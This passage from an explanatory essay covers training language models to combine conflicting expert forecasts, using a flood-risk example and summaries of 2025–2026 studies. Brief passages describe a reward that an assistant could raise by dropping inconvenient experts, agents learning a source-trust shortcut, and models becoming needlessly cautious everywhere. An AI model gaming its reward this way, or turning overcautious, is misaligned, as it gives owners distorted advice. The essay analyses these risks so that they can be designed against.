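A scoring rule can teach a model to pool experts' beliefs without anyone choosing a pooling rule. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of past cases in which one expert put a building's flood risk at 10% and another put it at 50%. The Brier reward is highest if the model states the share of those buildings that flooded, whether that was 30% or 22%. If the cases also describe the experts' evidence, the model can learn to multiply the odds when the evidence is independent and to average the two forecasts when the experts made rival assumptions about the council.

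Scoring forecasts can't teach the model what to do when no weights on the experts can be defended. The Brier score needs a single number, so a reply of "between 10% and 50%" can't be scored until someone reduces it to one number. Band and colleagues' reward would score that reply, but only through the number a reader derived from it. Both methods score a 30% forecast the same way whether it is based on a century of records or on two reports that nobody can reconcile. The model will also use whatever weights worked in training, even for a building unlike any it has seen.

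Rewarding the results of the advice would not solve this. If the reward were each owner's resulting utility, the model would learn to maximise expected utility for the flood rate in its training cases.

### Learning from exact Bayesian answers

A developer can also train a model to imitate worked answers. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and is then told which one the user wanted. After five rounds, a good assistant should be able to estimate roughly how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. There were only 624 possible users, so software could calculate the exact probability of each after every round.

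Qiu and colleagues trained three small models on two kinds of transcript. In one, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it recommended the flight that the exact calculation rated best, and this recommendation was often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows how often each model chose the right flight after five rounds.

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian answers |
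|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The exact calculation reached 81% accuracy, and random guessing would reach 33%. Training on good guesses worked better than training on correct answers, probably because good guesses show what someone can reasonably conclude from the evidence so far. By the same reasoning, a flood adviser might learn more from being told that the evidence supports a 68% chance of flooding than that the building flooded. The artificial worlds that Shao and colleagues built could supply many such examples, since each world has one correct probability.

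Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined what this training changes inside a model. The Gemma model trained on Bayesian answers made the same choice as the exact calculation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on correct answers. They also estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity and worked out which flight best fit those beliefs. The Bayesian-trained model chose about as well as its beliefs allowed. The other model did not use all the information in its beliefs when making recommendations. Giving it the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs improved its choices, but not to the Bayesian-trained model's level. A developer who has taught an assistant to state good probabilities should therefore still check what it recommends.

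In both studies, the teacher always maximised expected utility under a single belief, so a model that imitates it perfectly will have learned nothing about any other decision rule.

### Learning which reports add evidence

An assistant also has to learn when a new report adds no information. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated sets of cases that differed only in how the reports were related. During training, they penalised a model for changing its probability when a report repeated an earlier observation. They also penalised it if its response to a new observation depended on how many repeats had come before.

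They compared this with training on correct probabilities alone, using two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. The new training reduced the error in the models' responses to new evidence by 41% and 44%, respectively. After eight repeats of old evidence, Qwen's log-odds had shifted by an average of 1.01 with the ordinary training and 0.09 with the new training. An upward shift of 1.01 would raise a flood estimate from 30% to 54% and change the advice from raising the floor to building a wall. A shift of 0.09 would raise the estimate only to 32%.

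After the new training, the models still took new reports into account. One test presented the same report once as a copy and once as a new observation. With the ordinary training, the difference between Qwen's responses to the two was about 3% of what it should have been, and with the new training it was 78%. Part of this improvement may have come from more varied examples, because the new method used 13 versions of each case and the ordinary one used seven. The prompts also stated which reports were based on which others, whereas an assistant reading web pages would have to work that out.

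A model may recognise that two sources are related and still count them as independent evidence. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.5 recognised in all ten trials that two medical reports came from the same study. But in five other trials, when asked to weigh the evidence, it counted the second report as independent support every time. Telling the model how the reports were related corrected this for GPT-5.5, but not for a Qwen model. These were only a few trials, but they suggest that training should reward models for the final probability they give, not just for recognising that two sources are related.

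Badly chosen examples can teach a model to judge sources by their reputation. The training set in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) contains 311 claims, and the correct verdict is "false" for every claim with a low-trust source. A model could therefore get those verdicts right without reading the evidence. An assistant that learned this shortcut would dismiss the drainage engineer who found a collapsed pipe if the engineer's website looked untrustworthy.

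### Weighting several models by their record

A developer can also ask several models and weight their answers, instead of training one model to pool. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted Cooke's idea of testing experts on seed questions with known answers. They weight each model in each subject in proportion to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers. A model with a geometric mean of 80% gets twice the weight of one with 40%.

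With three strong models on a standard multiple-choice test, the weights made almost no difference. The weights helped more with seven models of mixed quality on a harder test, where the weighted pool got 87.8% right and the equal-weight pool 83.8%. The best single model got 88.0% right, but it gave wrong answers with more than 70% confidence almost twice as often as the weighted pool.

Subject-specific weights helped most when some of the panel was unreliable. Zheng and Zhang added five artificial experts to three real models and made the added experts confidently wrong about economics. Accuracy on economics questions was 67% with equal weighting and 89% with subject-specific weighting. An assistant might give A more weight on rivers and B more on drains, but it would need enough resolved questions about each subject.

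Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts*, let the weights vary with each question. Their results don't support their claim that this method consistently outperforms fixed weights, because averaging with question-specific weights and averaging with fixed weights both had an accuracy of 66.54%. Another version of their method was the best calibrated, but its accuracy was only 64.83%. All three "experts" were the same model with different instructions, so they may not have differed enough for the weights to matter. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) applies learned weights to forecasting, fitting both linear and log-odds pools to models' past forecasts.

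All these methods assume that the next question resembles the ones used to set the weights, so they help least in the cases robust rules are meant for.

### Keeping a set of beliefs or stating a prior

Some systems keep several beliefs without weighting them. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* describes one that gets its beliefs from five adapters trained in different ways on the same data. It gives a single answer only if interval dominance rules out all the others.

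On multiple-choice questions, three models with such adapters gave a single answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were correct. The system gave a single answer less often when the evidence was bad, without anyone having to choose a confidence threshold. On questions about a passage of text, it gave one 31% to 48% of the time with the right passage, but only 4% to 8% when the researchers replaced the passage with a wrong one.

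A developer who knows how bad a mistake is can also set a threshold. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one −k and no answer 0, the system should give an answer only if every adapter assigns it a probability of at least k/(1 + k). If a mistake is four times as bad as a correct answer is good, the threshold is 80%. This rule applies maximin expected utility to the choice between answering and not answering.

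Averaging the same five adapters worked nearly as well as using the set of beliefs on ordinary questions. When the researchers dropped the 20% of passage questions on which Gemma's answers were least certain, Gemma got 85.0% of the rest right with the set and 84.5% with the average. The set was more useful for detecting altered evidence, although a measure based on the average did better on one of the three models.

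Another problem for the flood owner is that the set reflects disagreement among the adapters rather than between the experts. If all five adapters averaged A's and B's figures to get 30%, the system would treat the 30% figure as certain. To protect the owner, the set would have to contain A's and B's own beliefs.

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, take the opposite view, that a system needs a prior to resolve a conflict well. They study conflicts between a retrieved document and what the model already knows. The user supplies the prior, which is the share of documents that are right. Any rule that ignores this share, such as always trusting the document, does well in some settings and badly in others. In their tests, one group of methods scored between 64 and 72 with correct documents and between −57 and −74 with false ones, where the score is the percentage of right answers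 minus the percentage of wrong ones. They also show that the size of a disagreement doesn't reveal who is right, so the 40-point gap between A and B is the same whichever of them is mistaken.

Pham and Tran's system estimates the probability that each candidate answer is correct, then adjusts the answers that came from the document:

new odds = old odds × (odds that a document is right here ÷ odds that one was right in training).

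The system learned from cases in which 25% of the documents were right. If the user states that 75% are right, the system multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by nine, which raises a 50% probability to 90%. It gives its best candidate answer if that answer's probability is above 50%, and otherwise abstains.

On Pham and Tran's own benchmark, their system scored 45.3 with a Qwen model and 35.0 with a Llama model, while the best alternatives scored 29.4 and 27.5. When they varied the share of correct documents and gave the system the true share, it led by as much as 26 points and was never significantly worse. It did less well on outside tests. In one, where 89% of the documents contained altered information, it scored −29.1 with Llama, while a method that ignored the documents scored −9.5. In that test, the system gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of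 the time. In a test on housing law, where the model had little knowledge, the system scored 2.0 and a plain prompt scored 11.4.

The two sets of results come from different tests, so they don't show which approach is better, but they suggest when to use each. If records show how often local flood inspections are right, the assistant should use that figure. If nobody knows, asking the owner for a prior only replaces the assistant's guess with the owner's. The assistant could instead try a range of priors, and would need a decision rule only if its advice changed across that range.

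### A reward for robust advice

A developer who wanted robust advice could reward it directly:

reward = −(largest regret of the recommended option across the experts' beliefs).

This is a proposal, and no published study seems to have trained a model with it. In the flood example, the reward is −5 for raising the floor, −20 for either doing nothing or building the wall, and −37.5 for installing the pump. A short program can calculate these rewards from the utilities and the experts' probabilities. Unlike a scoring rule, this method could therefore train a model on decisions whose outcomes nobody will know for decades.

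The reward tends to favour middling options. Suppose the building's foundations rule out raising the floor, but the owner could fit the flood-proof doors described earlier, with a utility of 60 in a flood and 74 otherwise. Their largest regret is 17.4, so recommending them earns a higher reward than recommending either doing nothing or building the wall. But the doors aren't the best remaining option at any flood probability. The mistake is small at 30%, where their expected utility is only 0.2 points lower than that of the other two. Over thousands of examples, though, a model might learn to recommend the compromise without checking the figures.

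The reward also depends on which experts are on the panel. If the example included the expert who predicts floods from the phases of the moon, building the wall would earn the highest reward. An assistant that finds its own experts could also raise its reward by leaving some out. With only A on the panel, doing nothing has no regret and earns the maximum reward of 0. The developer would therefore have to fix the panel before the model saw the problem. The developer would also have to fix the list of options, because adding one can change every regret.

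Most importantly, the reward builds in an attitude to risk that should be the owner's. An owner who wants the best result if B is right should build the wall, but a model that recommended it would score 15 points less than one that recommended raising the floor. A fairer version would state each owner's attitude in the prompt and change the formula to match, so that the model would have to learn to follow that attitude instead of its own. The reward could be the option's lowest expected utility for a cautious owner, and its expected utility at 30% for an owner content to trust both experts equally.

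Even this version of the regret reward should apply only when no weights can be defended. If independent evidence puts the flood probability at 68%, the wall is the better choice, but the regret reward would still teach the model to recommend raising the floor. A training set should therefore include both kinds of case, and use a scoring rule when the evidence determines a probability. Otherwise, the model might learn to treat every disagreement as a reason for caution.

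### Whether the training would carry over

Qiu and colleagues found evidence that such skills transfer. After Gemma was trained only on flights, its accuracy rose from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% at recommending real products in a simulated online shop. But all these tasks involved inferring a user's preferences from past choices, which is a different skill from choosing between a wall and a raised floor when experts disagree. Damani and colleagues' calibration gains transferred only partly, and the probabilities from Pham and Tran's system became unreliable on new kinds of text.

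Anthropic's research on alignment training supports teaching a model the reasons for a behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. In experiments on older Claude models, Kutasov and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026) found that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test with fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's results on that test but not in separate audits.

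Examples scored by regret resemble that last kind of training. A model could learn to choose the raised floor in thousands of flood problems and still give a patient a single averaged figure when two surgeons disagree. Examples that explain why one owner should care about the largest regret and another about the average might carry over better to other kinds of problem. The Anthropic experiments concerned misbehaviour rather than decision rules, and nobody has tested this for advice under disagreement.

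The training may not carry over to new subjects. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer should therefore leave whole subjects, such as medicine or investment, out of training and test the model on them. The test should include cases where caution is wrong, because otherwise a model that had only become more cautious everywhere could pass.
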